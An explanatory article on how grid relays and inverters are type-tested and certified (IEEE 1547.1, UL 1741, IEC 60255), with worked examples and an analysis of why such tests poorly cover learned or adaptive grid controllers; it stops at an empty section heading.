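# Certifying AI controllers for the power grid: type tests and simulation-based stress tests

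## Grid controllers, AI and the purpose of certification

To certify grid equipment, an independent body establishes that a device on the electricity network will behave as a published standard requires. Most equipment is certified on the basis of a type test, in which a laboratory tests a sample unit against a fixed list of conditions and buyers take the result to hold for every unit of the same design. The method was developed for devices whose response an engineer could set out on a page. Some newer controllers choose their actions using a trained neural network or an optimisation program, and their response is too complex to set out this way. One proposal is to test these controllers in simulation, on a modelled grid that has faults, lost communications and false measurements. It is an open question whether the results of such tests are enough to justify a certificate.

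### What a grid has to keep within limits

An alternating-current grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Frequency, the number of cycles that voltage and current complete each second, indicates how well they match. It is nominally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe and much of the rest of the world. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and frequency falls across the whole interconnected grid. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies more locally. It falls at the far end of a heavily loaded line and rises where rooftop solar panels feed power in. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report on transmission and distribution companies, gives 60 Hz and a band of 5% either side of nominal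 voltage as examples of constraints that a generic black-box model might ignore.

Lines also have a limit on how much current they can carry, because current heats the conductor, which expands and sags towards whatever is underneath. Long lines can reach another limit first, because above a certain power flow the generators at the two ends can no longer stay synchronised.

A fault is a short circuit, in which lightning, a branch or a failed insulator opens a path that the current should not have. The current jumps to many times its normal value, and nearby voltage collapses until a circuit breaker disconnects the damaged element. The power that element carried then shifts at once to the remaining lines. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, running a grid of N elements so that the loss of any one leaves the rest within their limits. For example, two identical parallel lines that can each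 carry 1,000 megawatts could together carry 2,000, but under N-1, operators hold the pair to about 1,000 because either line may suddenly have to carry everything.

In September 2011, the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line in Arizona, the kind of event that N-1 is meant to cover, set off a blackout that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in the American Southwest. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2019) cites the case in support of automated emergency control because the outage spread over 11 minutes, too quickly for control room operators to stop it.

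### Protection, control and advice

Relays protect the grid by measuring current or voltage and opening a breaker when the measurement meets a set condition. A fast relay operates within one or two cycles (a cycle at 60 Hz lasts 16.7 milliseconds), and the breaker needs a few more cycles to interrupt the current. A relay that trips too late lets equipment burn, and one that trips without cause disconnects a healthy line, possibly when the grid most needs it.

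Control is continuous or repeated adjustment. The classic case is droop, the rule by which a generator raises its output as frequency falls:

ΔP / P_rated = −(Δf / f₀) / R

Here ΔP is the change in output, P_rated the generator's rated output, Δf the change in frequency, f₀ the nominal frequency and R the droop setting, often 5%. If frequency on a 60 Hz grid drops by 0.06 Hz (0.1%), a generator with a 5% setting adds 0.1/5 of its rating, or 2%. Anyone who knows R can predict the response, apart from a small dead band and the limits of the machine. Slower layers of control supplement droop. A central program sends corrections to power plants every few seconds, and a dispatch program decides every few minutes how much each plant should produce. A bad controller at any of these layers can cause damage gradually, by feeding an oscillation or by taking a series of small steps that each look harmless.

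Many systems that utilities call AI dispatch do neither job, because they advise a person who then acts. China Daily (2025) describes one called Qihang, which State Grid's Jiaxing company built for its distribution network in Zhejiang province. On 30 July 2025, a line tripped a few hours after Typhoon Co-may came ashore, and the dispatcher on duty dealt with it with Qihang's help. By contrast, Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a pilot in Xinchang County, in the same province, in which an AI agent issued commands. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local network. According to Xinhua, the agent instantly issued commands to halt hydropower units and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines.

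The Xinchang agent works in closed loop, meaning its actions change the grid and the changed grid becomes its next input. A wrong command from it goes straight to a hydropower station, whereas a dispatcher can still reject a wrong suggestion from Qihang. That protection depends on the dispatcher having time to check the suggestion. PNNL (2021) noted that grid conditions can change in fractions of a second, while some tools described as "real time" lag events by five to 15 minutes. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation and no means of checking it adds little safety.

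### Three kinds of adaptive controller

An adaptive controller bases its response on learned parameters, an optimiser or recent data, not on a fixed published characteristic like the droop formula. The term covers controllers built in very different ways.

The frozen network is the simplest controller to describe. Engineers train a neural network, often by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator to maximise a reward), then permanently fix its parameters and install it. Its action is u = π(x; θ), where x is the measurements, with any stored history, π is the network and θ is the fixed parameters. The controller behaves differently in a heatwave and in a storm because its inputs differ, but it returns the same action for the same inputs, even ten years apart.

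An optimiser has usually learned nothing. At each step it takes the latest measurements, a forecast and a mathematical model of the network, and solves for the best actions that respect the limits. In model predictive control, the commonest form, it solves

minimise Σ c(x_k, u_k), subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and every x_k within its limits

over a horizon of H future steps, where c is the cost of being in state x_k and taking action u_k, and f is the model that predicts the next state. It applies only the first action, waits for new measurements and solves again. Its response shifts with the forecast, the network model and even the solver, which may fail to finish in time.

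A controller that learns in service keeps changing its parameters θ after installation, using data from the grid it controls. The same inputs can therefore produce different actions in March and June, even though nobody has issued an update.

People often mistake frozen networks and optimisers for controllers that keep learning in service, partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Adaptive" may mean only that the output changes with conditions. "Reinforcement learning" describes how a controller got its parameters, not whether they change afterwards. Xinhua uses both terms for the Xinchang system, but neither shows whether the agent is still learning. The distinction matters because the familiar objection that nobody can certify something that keeps changing fully applies only to learning in service. A laboratory can copy a frozen network exactly and test the copy. If a supplier retrains the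 network every month, each version is still a frozen network that could be tested before it is installed.

The term "AI controller" covers adaptive controllers whose behaviour came from data or simulation, whether or not they keep learning. It does not cover pure optimisers. Hybrids are harder to classify. Stewart and colleagues describe designs in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check, or a simpler optimisation, verifies it.

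### What utilities run today

Optimisers are in daily use on the power grid. Economic dispatch (deciding how much each plant should produce) and unit commitment (deciding which plants should be switched on) have long relied on mathematical programming. The French transmission operator RTE uses optimising controllers to relieve overloaded lines.

Learned models are common in utilities too, mostly for prediction. Researchers were already trying neural networks for load forecasting in 1990, according to Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*. ERCOT, which operates the grid for about 90% of Texas's load, used machine learning only to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads and to detect unusual market prices, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). For real-time operation,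 the same paper envisages recommendations to operators. California's system operator is piloting an assistant that summarises outage reports for staff. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs as applications. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, covers joint work by ERCOT and MIT on planning new grid connections. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission comes closer to control, funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

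Learned controllers that act on the grid themselves are much rarer. Viebahn (2022) called reinforcement learning for power-system decisions a research niche without substantial deployment. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) still describes real-world deployment as limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) attributes this to safety constraints, the amount of training experience the method needs, and the need for sound behaviour in rare but critical events.

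Stewart and colleagues present one closed-loop success, at Entergy Louisiana, where software uses smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are close to failure. They report that it prevented 536 outages. Most of what they describe is predicting failures and then replacing the transformers. They add that the system reroutes power automatically, but they do not explain which part of that decision the learned model makes. Xinchang is the clearer example of closed-loop operation. Its operator reports solar forecasts that are 97.2% accurate and a rise of about 32% in the local use of renewable energy, and plans to extend the system within the province. Neither figure measures how often the agent issues a wrong command.

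Learned protection is further off. Stewart and colleagues list "autonomous grid control" with self-adjusting protection among commercial uses of AI, but their table names one product and no utility that uses it in that role. *Offline Reinforcement Learning on a Real-World Power Grid Control Problem* (Luce, 2026) describes an agent that learned from recorded voltages and currents to choose between tripping a line and waiting. Despite the title, the faults and the network were simulated. Learning in service is also still at the research stage. Agents have trained while operating simulated low-voltage grids, but the deployments that utilities reported in 2025 and 2026 include no clear case of this on a public grid.

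### What a certificate is for

A utility that connects fifty thousand inverters (the electronic converters between solar panels or batteries and the grid) cannot test each one in a laboratory, and would rather not test any if a competent laboratory has already done so. A certificate lets it rely on that laboratory's work. The certified claim is that any unit of this design, with this software, will respond within the standard's limits under the standard's conditions. The laboratory observed only a sample, on particular days, so the claim is an inference. Its strength depends on how alike the units are and how well the standard's conditions represent those the units will meet.

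The claim is also narrow, because a relay can pass every test in its standard and still black out a town if someone enters the wrong setting. Utilities therefore study how a large plant will behave at its particular place on the grid, and often test it again on site. Conformity assessment is the whole procedure for showing that equipment or a plant meets a standard, and the laboratory certificate is one part of it.

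Buyers rely more on that part when a product uses AI, for two reasons. First, AI products are opaque. An expert quoted by Wilden said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A utility in that position cannot check a supplier's claims against its own records. Second, the same model may run on many devices, so an error in it would appear in all of them at once. Itron, a maker of electricity meters, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that AI models can run at the meter. Stewart and colleagues list voltage optimisation among the potential uses.

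### Who writes standards, tests and regulates

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards that its member countries' national committees vote on, including the 60255 series for relays. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes many of the standards that North American utilities use. IEEE 1547 covers small generators and batteries on distribution networks, and IEEE 2800 covers large solar, wind and battery plants on the transmission grid. UL began in 1894 as a laboratory that tested electrical goods for fire insurers, and is now three organisations. UL Research Institutes, a non-profit, does safety research; UL Standards & Engagement, also a non-profit, writes standards, including UL 1741 for inverters; and UL Solutions, a company, tests and certifies products in competition with other laboratories such as Intertek. Accreditation bodies check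 the laboratories' competence. The standards are voluntary until a law, a grid code or a connection contract makes them binding.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the large plants connected to it. In the United States, these standards take effect once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and FERC can order NERC to write or revise one. NERC and its regional entities audit companies and can fine them. Their authority covers the owners and operators of the grid and of power plants but not manufacturers, and NERC does not certify relays or controllers. A utility that installs an AI controller is therefore accountable to NERC for how the grid then behaves, even if the controller is certified. NERC's position is that human operators keep authority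 over real-time decisions. State commissions oversee most local distribution.

As of September 2025, AI in the electricity sector was not widely regulated, and Stewart and colleagues expected standards to fall behind adoption. Equipment standards still apply to the hardware that runs the software, so an inverter with a neural network inside it has to pass the same type tests as any other inverter.

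## How relays and inverters are type-tested

Engineers test grid equipment at four stages, which IEEE 1547.1-2020 defines for equipment covered by IEEE 1547 (IEEE, 2020). The type test comes first and is the most thorough, and engineers run it on one or more samples of a design. The manufacturer then runs a short production test on every unit before shipping it. For an inverter, this test mainly checks whether the unit responds correctly to abnormal voltage and frequency. Engineers run a commissioning test on site after installation and periodic tests during service, as agreed between the utility and the owner.

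Type tests look for design mistakes, production tests for bad components and periodic tests for wear. Commissioning tests look mostly for installation mistakes, which can happen even after thorough factory testing, as Schneider Electric's *Relay Commissioning* points out. In *Testing Line Distance Relays During Their Life Cycle*, Calero and Swaminathan (2016) advise technicians on site to check the wiring and only a few points of the relay's response. They consider four points enough for a distance relay, which uses the ratio of voltage to current to estimate how far away a fault is. Both work for the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, and they see little need for periodic tests of a modern relay beyond its measurements and output contacts. One utility they worked with in the United Arab Emirates schedules no periodic tests and relies on the relay's self-checks.

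The later stages can use so few checks because engineers have already studied the design in a laboratory. A flaw in the relay's logic that they missed there could easily go unnoticed in a four-point check on site too.

### Insulation, surges and interference

The first tests check whether a relay's hardware can survive in a substation, since the relay's decisions don't matter if the hardware fails. These tests come mainly from the IEC 60255 series and the IEEE C37.90 family.

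To test insulation, the laboratory typically applies 2,000 volts for a minute between circuits that should be isolated from each other, then short impulses of about 5,000 volts that imitate the effect of lightning. IEEE C37.90.1 covers surges, the fast bursts of voltage that travel along substation wiring when a switch opens nearby. IEEE C37.90.2 covers interference from radio transceivers, such as a technician's handheld radio. The relay runs during the surge and interference tests, and it must not trip falsely or lose its settings.

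These tests establish that the electronics keep working, but not whether the program, learned or not, makes good decisions.

### Testing when a relay trips

The functional tests cover those decisions. For overcurrent relays, which trip when current is too high, the standard is IEC 60255-151 (IEC, 2009). It sets minimum requirements for steady conditions and for conditions that change during the measurement. It has separate accuracy requirements for the current at which the relay responds, the time it takes to operate and the time it takes to reset.

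The laboratory connects the relay to a test set, a programmable source that imitates the currents and voltages the relay would receive from the grid. The laboratory first raises the current slowly until the relay starts to respond. This current, called the pick-up value, should be close to the relay's setting. The laboratory then lowers the current to find the value at which the relay resets.

Next comes timing. Many overcurrent relays follow an inverse-time curve, on which a larger current produces a faster trip. This gives a relay close to the fault time to act before one further back, so that fewer customers lose power. The general formula is

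t = TMS × [k / ((I / I_s)^α − 1) + c]

Here t is the trip time in seconds, I is the measured current, I_s is the current setting, and TMS is the time multiplier setting, which stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The constants k, α and c determine the curve's shape, and IEC publishes them in an annex to the standard. For the common "standard inverse" curve, k is 0.14, α is 0.02 and c is zero.

Suppose a relay receives 1 ampere for every 400 amperes on the line. An engineer sets I_s to 1 ampere and TMS to 0.2. To imitate a fault of 2,000 amperes, the laboratory injects 5 amperes, five times the setting. The expected trip time is

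t = 0.2 × 0.14 / (5^0.02 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.0327 = 0.856 seconds

If the manufacturer declares a 5% tolerance, the relay passes when it trips between 0.813 and 0.899 seconds. At twice the setting, the expected trip time is 2.01 seconds.

Technicians use the same method in the field. Siemens' *Reyrolle 7SR5, Overcurrent Protection Device, Device Manual* (2019) gives expected trip times at two and five times the setting, which for one curve with a time multiplier of 1 are 3.8 and 1.69 seconds. Testing well above the setting avoids having a good relay fail the test because of a tiny error in the test current. On the standard inverse curve, a 1% error in current changes the trip time by about 0.6% at five times the setting, but by more than 10% at 1.1 times the setting.

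The reset test checks how the relay behaves after the current falls. Older relays had a metal disc that turned towards the trip position during a fault and took time to turn back. Some modern relays imitate this in software, so a second fault during the reset produces a faster trip. The Siemens manual describes a test in which the technician trips the relay, removes the current for half of the full reset time and applies the same current again. The second trip should take half as long as the first.

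All of these tests compare a measurement with a number that can be calculated beforehand. Distance relays are harder to test because their response depends on several quantities. Calero and Swaminathan warn that the test voltages and currents must be consistent with a realistic source behind the relay, or the element that determines the fault's direction may block a correct trip. They add that when a relay fails a laboratory test, the most likely cause is a wrong parameter in the test software.

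Some utilities therefore go further than the type test and connect the relay to a real-time simulation of their own grid. When the relay trips, the simulated breaker opens and the simulated currents change, so the test runs in closed loop. The utility in the Emirates does this before it accepts a new model, to check that the relay trips for faults on its own line and does not trip for faults elsewhere. This kind of simulation is an established way to assess a relay, but the buyer does it for a particular application, and a standard type certificate does not depend on it.

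Relay manufacturers also do much of the type testing themselves. Siemens' *Test Report* (2017) for the SIPROTEC 7SJ66 relay records tests that a Siemens laboratory in Berlin carried out for a Siemens company in Nanjing. Calero and Swaminathan write that manufacturers obtain a third-party certificate only in some cases. When a manufacturer publishes a relay's response, a buyer with a test set can check it by repeating the measurements.

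### Thirty years of tests for one relay

A modern relay may combine dozens of functions, each with its own settings. *Protection Relay Testing and Commissioning* (2019), a training course from Decatur Professional Development, lists at least 14 tests for a single overcurrent function, including tests of the accuracy of the reset timers and the effect of signals that block the function.

The course also includes an estimate that appears in the *Network Protection and Automation Guide*, a handbook from relay manufacturers. On one relay development project, a single person would have needed 4 years to write the functional test specifications, 30 years to complete the tests and several more years to write the reports, even though every function in that relay had a defined response. The estimate is for one unnamed project, so it shows the scale of the problem rather than an average.

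Manufacturers solved most of this with automation. An engineer writes each test once as a script. Software then calculates the voltages and currents, sends them to the test set, times the relay's output, compares it with the expected value and files the result. Even at one person's pace, a test set running day and night could do thirty years of that person's work, about 60,000 hours, in about seven years. Ten test sets could do it in about eight months. Inverter laboratories have adopted the same approach, using scripts to run the IEEE 1547.1 procedures.

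Automation shortens the 30 years much more than the 4, because someone still has to decide which conditions matter and what the right response to each is. In Calero and Swaminathan's example of an automated test, software plots the measured boundary of a distance relay's trip zone against the boundary in the data sheet. Without the data sheet, the software could plot the measured boundary just as quickly, but it could not determine whether the relay passed.

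### From IEEE 1547.1 to a UL certificate

Inverters have a more formal route to approval. IEEE 1547 sets the requirements and IEEE 1547.1 the tests, but neither defines a certification process. In the United States, UL 1741 fills the gap. A recognised laboratory runs the IEEE tests and the inverter then receives a certificate under UL 1741. (Large plants on the transmission grid have their own procedure, IEEE 2800.2, which relies more on simulation.)

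California wanted inverters to support the grid during disturbances, so UL published Supplement A to UL 1741 in September 2016. *Validating the Test Procedures* describes it as a stopgap until the new IEEE standards were ready. The current rules came later, in Supplement SB, which brought in the full requirements of IEEE 1547-2018 and the tests of IEEE 1547.1-2020. According to a notice from Intertek, Supplement SB was revised in September 2021.

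The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) and Sandia National Laboratories checked the test procedures by trying them on real inverters and shared the lessons with the standards' working groups, according to NREL. Work on a new edition of IEEE's *Standard Conformance Test Procedures for Equipment Interconnecting Distributed Energy Resources* formally began in June 2026, but the 2020 edition still applies.

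UL's *Certificate of Compliance* for one range of inverters states that "representative samples" met the requirements. IEEE's rules require all samples to have identical hardware, software and firmware, and the laboratory to record the version numbers. The rules allow results for one inverter to cover others of the same design with between 50% and 200% of its power rating. If an inverter fails and the manufacturer modifies it, the laboratory decides which earlier tests to repeat.

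### Riding through a voltage sag

When a fault pulls voltage down over a wide area, it affects thousands of inverters at once. If they all disconnect, the grid loses their power when it is already under stress. Ride-through means staying connected and behaving as required during such a disturbance.

To test it, the laboratory connects the inverter to a programmable source in place of the grid and lowers the voltage in steps. It first disables or widens the inverter's own voltage trip settings, so that they cannot end the test early. IEEE defines three performance categories, and Category III requires the longest ride-through:

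| Voltage, % of nominal | Minimum duration | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 88–100 | 5 seconds before the sag | Normal operation |
| 0–5 | First second of the sag | Stop supplying current without tripping |
| 0–50 | Until 10 seconds into the sag | Supply current or remain paused, without tripping |
| 50–70 | Until 20 seconds into the sag | Supply current |
| 88–100 | 120 seconds after the sag | Normal operation |

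Where the inverter has to supply current, it must stay synchronised and keep the current at 80% or more of its pre-sag value. The laboratory repeats the sequence at high and low power, with the sag on one, two and all three phases. It also applies three sags back to back, because a real fault may return after a breaker recloses.

The same inverter must then pass the islanding test described below. If the laboratory used a new one, damage from a ride-through test would go unnoticed.

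### Following the volt-var curve

Inverters can also help regulate voltage through reactive power, which flows back and forth in every cycle and does no net work. Injecting reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A volt-var curve specifies how much the inverter should inject or absorb at each voltage.

Under the default curve for Category B, which has the wider reactive power range, the inverter should neither inject nor absorb reactive power between 98% and 102% of nominal voltage. Injection rises linearly as voltage falls below 98%, reaching 44% of the inverter's power rating at 92%, and absorption rises linearly above 102%, reaching 44% at 108%. At 105% voltage, halfway up the slope, the inverter should absorb 22% of its rating.

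The pass band around this value is wide. IEEE 1547 requires inverters to measure voltage to within 1% of nominal and reactive power to within 5% of their rating, and the laboratory allows one and a half times each error. With a voltage error of up to 1.5% either way, the expected absorption can be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Allowing a further 7.5% for reactive power error widens the range to between 3.5% and 40.5%. On the flat parts of the curve, where a small voltage error makes no difference, the band extends only 7.5% either side.

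The laboratory tests many points on the curve because passing at one point with a lenient tolerance would prove little. It steps the voltage to just below and just above each corner of the curve, and checks that the output reaches the required value at the required speed. Each pass has up to 24 steps, and the laboratory makes 15 passes with different curves, reference voltages and power levels. It keeps the inverter's other control functions off throughout. An inverter that follows the curve at all of these points very probably follows it in between, because the curve consists of straight lines.

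The voltage source in this test is deliberately stiff, so the inverter's output hardly changes the voltage. IEEE requires the laboratory to hold the voltage within 1% of the set value. On a real feeder, the inverter's reactive power would shift the voltage, and the inverter would respond to the shift. IEEE gives guidance on relating this closed-loop response to the inverter's response on its own, but the standard test measures only the latter.

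### Detecting an island

An island forms when a section of the network loses its connection to the rest but local generators keep it energised. Utility workers may then assume a live line is dead, and reconnecting the section out of step can damage equipment. IEEE 1547 requires an inverter to detect an unintentional island and stop supplying it within two seconds.

This is difficult when local generation exactly matches local consumption, because voltage and frequency barely change when the connection opens. The test recreates this situation:

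1. The laboratory connects the inverter to a voltage source and to a load made of a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. The load resonates close to grid frequency, which helps to keep an island alive.
2. It adjusts the load until the power through the switch to the voltage source is below 2% of the inverter's rating.
3. With the island detection off, it opens the switch. The circuit must stay energised for 10 seconds, which proves that the setup can sustain an island.
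4. It turns the detection on, opens the switch again and measures how long the inverter takes to stop.
5. It varies the inductor or capacitor in steps of 1%, from 95% to 105% of the balanced value, and repeats the settings that produced the longest times.

The ten cases cover different power levels and control functions. Some use the most aggressive volt-var settings, because a function that stabilizes voltage can also stabilize an island and keep it from being detected.

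IEEE allows the laboratory to simulate the load and the switch in real time and link them to the physical inverter through power amplifiers. This is a form of hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real equipment runs against a simulated grid. The simulation must use time steps of 50 microseconds or less, and the average delay between the simulated and physical voltages must be under 200 microseconds. Type tests can therefore already use a simulated grid, at least for a circuit of three components and a switch that the laboratory could also build and measure.

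### What the communication test leaves out

Utilities increasingly want to change inverter settings remotely, so IEEE 1547.1 includes an interoperability test. The inverter must support at least one of the protocols IEEE 2030.5, DNP3 and SunSpec Modbus. The laboratory reads the inverter's ratings and measurements through its communication port and compares them with known values. It then writes at least two values for each adjustable setting, reads each one back and checks that the inverter's behaviour has changed to match.

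QualityLogic (2021) described this as essentially a spot check of the other type tests. Its diagram shows that the test does not cover the utility's control software, any company that manages a fleet of inverters, or any gateway between them and the inverter. The link to them may be proprietary.

IEEE states that the test also excludes messages that are malformed or contain invalid values. For SunSpec Modbus, the laboratory leaves encryption off. Passing the test therefore shows that an inverter obeys correct commands, but not whether it responds sensibly to corrupted commands or to valid but malicious ones.

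### Four assumptions behind a type certificate

A type test applies results from a few samples to every unit of a design. This is reasonable under four assumptions, which hold well for an overcurrent relay but much less well for an adaptive controller.

The laboratory assumes that only a few inputs affect how a device behaves. An overcurrent relay responds mainly to current and time, so a few dozen tests can cover its normal range. To limit the inputs when testing an inverter's volt-var function, the laboratory turns off the other functions and varies only the voltage. IEEE adds a separate test of which function takes priority when several are active, but this test covers only selected combinations.

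Type testing also assumes a published response to compare with. The inverse-time formula and the volt-var curve both give the correct output for every input. Even IEEE's tolerance formula is valid only for a curve whose output never rises as the input rises. The islanding test is a partial exception, because manufacturers use their own detection methods and the laboratory needs only the time limit to judge them. This works because engineers know what the hardest case is and can build it on a bench.

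Type testing relies on a device's behaviour staying the same after the test. Calero and Swaminathan argue that one relay can represent all relays with similar characteristics because they run the same program and it does not change over time. A laboratory can still test a little adaptation if it follows a known rule. For example, some inverters can slowly shift the centre of their volt-var curve to follow recent voltage, so the same voltage produces a different output later. Under the IEEE procedure, the laboratory switches this feature off for the main volt-var test and then tests it separately, with time constants of 300 and 5,000 seconds. After one time constant, the reactive power must have fallen below 10% of its maximum.

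Finally, certification assumes that the surrounding grid has little influence on the result. The stiff source in the volt-var test removes most of that influence, and the islanding test uses a single inverter. On a real feeder, dozens of inverters from different manufacturers may each use a different method to detect an island, and IEEE notes that their interactions may need separate study. It also cautions that type and commissioning tests may not predict exactly how equipment will perform in the field.

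## Why type tests say little about an adaptive controller

An adaptive controller can violate all four of the assumptions behind a type certificate. Testers have a better way to deal with the number of inputs than with the other problems, even though it looks like the worst of them.

### More combinations than anyone can test

A controller that manages a battery at a substation might read 13 inputs: three phase voltages, three phase currents, the grid's frequency, the battery's charge and temperature, the transformer's tap position, the electricity price, and forecasts of load and solar output. To test every combination of these inputs at five levels each, a laboratory would need to run 5^13 tests, or about 1.2 billion. At one minute per test, this would take about 2,300 years.

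Automation helps less here than it did with relays. Ten thousand simulators in parallel would finish in about three months, but five levels leave wide gaps, with test points between 90% and 110% of nominal voltage spaced 5% apart. Going from five levels to ten multiplies the number of tests by 2^13, or 8,192. If the controller also stores ten readings of each quantity, it has 130 inputs, and even with five levels the number of combinations has 91 digits.

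A volt-var curve has only a few straight pieces, with published corners. Many neural networks also compute functions made of linear pieces, but a large network can have millions of them, with unpublished boundaries. A network's good behaviour at two neighbouring test points is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves between them.

Testers can avoid this explosion by drawing conditions at random instead of working through a fixed list. If a controller fails in 1% of the possible scenarios, weighted by how likely testers are to draw them, 1,000 runs will turn up about ten failures on average, whether the controller has 13 inputs or 1,300. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one.

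Random sampling, however, estimates how often a controller fails and cannot establish that it never does. A failure that occurs once in a million scenarios will probably not appear in 1,000 runs. The estimate also depends on the distribution chosen for the scenarios. One based on last year's weather and load will give too little weight to conditions that didn't occur that year.

Because standards are public, a supplier can also train a learned controller on the fixed list of test conditions, deliberately or not. The controller may then perform better on those conditions than on any others. Newly drawn scenarios are harder to train for.

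### No correct answer to compare with

When a laboratory injects five times the set current into an overcurrent relay, the tester knows that the relay should trip after 0.856 seconds. Now suppose a learned controller has to relieve a line carrying 110% of its limit. It could reduce the output of a solar farm at the sending end, discharge a battery at the receiving end, or open a switch to reroute some of the power, and any of the three might work. If it discharges the battery at 4 megawatts, the tester has no formula for checking whether 4 is the right number.

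Testers have no formula for the controller's correct action. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and the obvious substitutes all have flaws. A tester could compare the controller with an optimiser that solves the same problem, but a different action may be just as good, and the optimiser's answer is only right for its own model of the network. Experienced operators could serve as the standard, but they disagree with each other, and for fast control there is no operator to copy. Testers could also compare the controller with its previous version, but some of the differences may be improvements.

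Pure optimisers are easier to check. Given the optimiser's network model and forecast, a tester can verify that its action respects every limit in the model and, for many types of problem, that no cheaper action does so. These checks show that the solver works, but not that the model matches the grid.

For a learned controller, the tester has to stop judging the action and start judging what happens to the grid. The criterion might be that, at every moment t of the test,

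V_min ≤ V_i(t) ≤ V_max at every point i, and I_j(t) ≤ I_j,max on every line j

where V is voltage and I is current. The islanding test, with its two-second limit, already works this way.

Outcome criteria need careful drafting. A controller that disconnects every customer keeps all the lines within their limits, so the tester also has to count the supply that customers lose. Some scenarios are so severe that no controller could prevent a breach, so the tester needs a baseline for comparison, such as the result of a simple fixed rule in the same scenario. A controller can also take a poor action without causing a breach because the grid happened to have plenty of spare capacity.

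Outcomes depend on both the controller and the grid. To observe an outcome, a tester therefore has to choose a grid, real or simulated, to run the controller on.

### One controller on two grids

A small model shows how much that decision matters. A controller measures the voltage V at regular steps and sets its reactive power Q in proportion to the error:

Q = −k(V − V_ref)

V_ref is the target voltage and k is the controller's gain. All quantities are in per unit (fractions of a rated value). With k = 10, a voltage 1% too high makes the controller absorb reactive power equal to 10% of its rating. This response is a little steeper than IEEE's default volt-var curve for Category B inverters, which has a slope of about 7.

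The grid responds to Q by shifting the voltage by XQ, where X is the reactance between the controller and the strong part of the grid. X is small near a large substation and big at the end of a long line. If e is the distance between the voltage and the value at which it would settle, then each step multiplies it:

e_next = −kX × e

The minus sign means that the controller overshoots to the other side each time. Whether the overshoots shrink or grow depends on whether kX is below or above 1. With k = 10 and a starting error of 2%:

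| Step | Error at X = 0.05 | Error at X = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2% | +2% |
| 1 | −1% | −3% |
| 2 | +0.5% | +4.5% |
| 3 | −0.25% | −6.75% |
| 4 | +0.125% | +10.1% |

Both columns use the same controller, but the voltage settles on the stronger grid and diverges on the weaker one. A real inverter would soon reach its limits, which would stop the swings from growing but wouldn't end them. If the inverter can inject or absorb at most 44% of its rating, the voltage at X = 0.15 would keep swinging about 6.6% either way.

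X can also take both values at the same place on different days. Three parallel lines, each with a reactance of 0.15, have a combined reactance of 0.05. If two of them go out of service, X rises to 0.15.

In a standard volt-var test the voltage source is stiff, so the reactance X is close to zero, and so is kX. The loop therefore looks stable whether the gain k is 10 or 100. A laboratory could add reactance between the source and the inverter, but a test at one value would show little about stability at others.

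Designers usually prevent such oscillations by slowing the controller down. If it moves a fraction a of the way towards its new target at each step, the multiplier becomes 1 − a(1 + kX). With a = 0.5, the loop settles at X = 0.15 and remains stable up to X = 0.3. An engineer who knows k and a can calculate that limit in advance and refuse to install the controller where X might exceed it.

A learned controller has no single gain k. Its gain is the slope of the network's response, which can differ between a quiet night and a windy afternoon. If the supplier gives the laboratory access to a frozen network, software can calculate the slope at any given point, but the laboratory still has to choose which points to check.

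### Controllers that pass alone and fail together

The same arithmetic applies to several controllers at one location. Each responds to the whole voltage error as if it were the only one, so N identical controllers act like a single controller with N times the gain. Suppose each has a gain of 2, measured on a common base, and X is 0.15. One controller gives kX = 0.3, and the voltage settles quickly. Three give 0.9, so the voltage swings for a long time before it settles. With a fourth, the multiplier reaches 1.2 and the voltage diverges, even though any one of the four could pass a laboratory test alone on this same grid.

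Engineers can account for the combined response of droop and volt-var curves by adding up the published slopes, but they cannot add up responses that no supplier has published. Training in a simulator may make things worse, because the simulator has to represent the neighbouring controllers. If it gives them fixed rules, a controller that performs well in training may never have interacted with another learned controller, let alone one that reacts to it.

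### How a tested controller goes out of date

Retraining produces a new controller, which the old certificate does not cover. Each parameter can affect the response to many inputs, so retraining on summer heatwaves may also change what the controller does in a winter storm. In ordinary firmware, by contrast, a programmer who edits one rule can usually find out which functions depend on it. Retraining at least comes with a new version number, which can trigger whatever re-testing the rules require, but when a controller learns in service, its parameters change without a new version number.

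A controller's input data can drift even when its parameters stay frozen and the installed software still matches the certificate. Suppose a supplier trains a network on five years of measurements from a suburb, and the residents then buy electric cars. Evening load rises beyond anything in the training data, and the network has to extrapolate. A replacement sensor that reads 1% high can have a similar effect.

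The grid can change while the controller's inputs look the same. When a parallel line goes out of service, an action that used to correct the voltage may overcorrect it. Relays have this problem too, but protection engineers have the formula for the settings and can recalculate them. The owner of a learned controller may have to retrain it, and the retrained controller is untested.

### Blue Cut and Odessa

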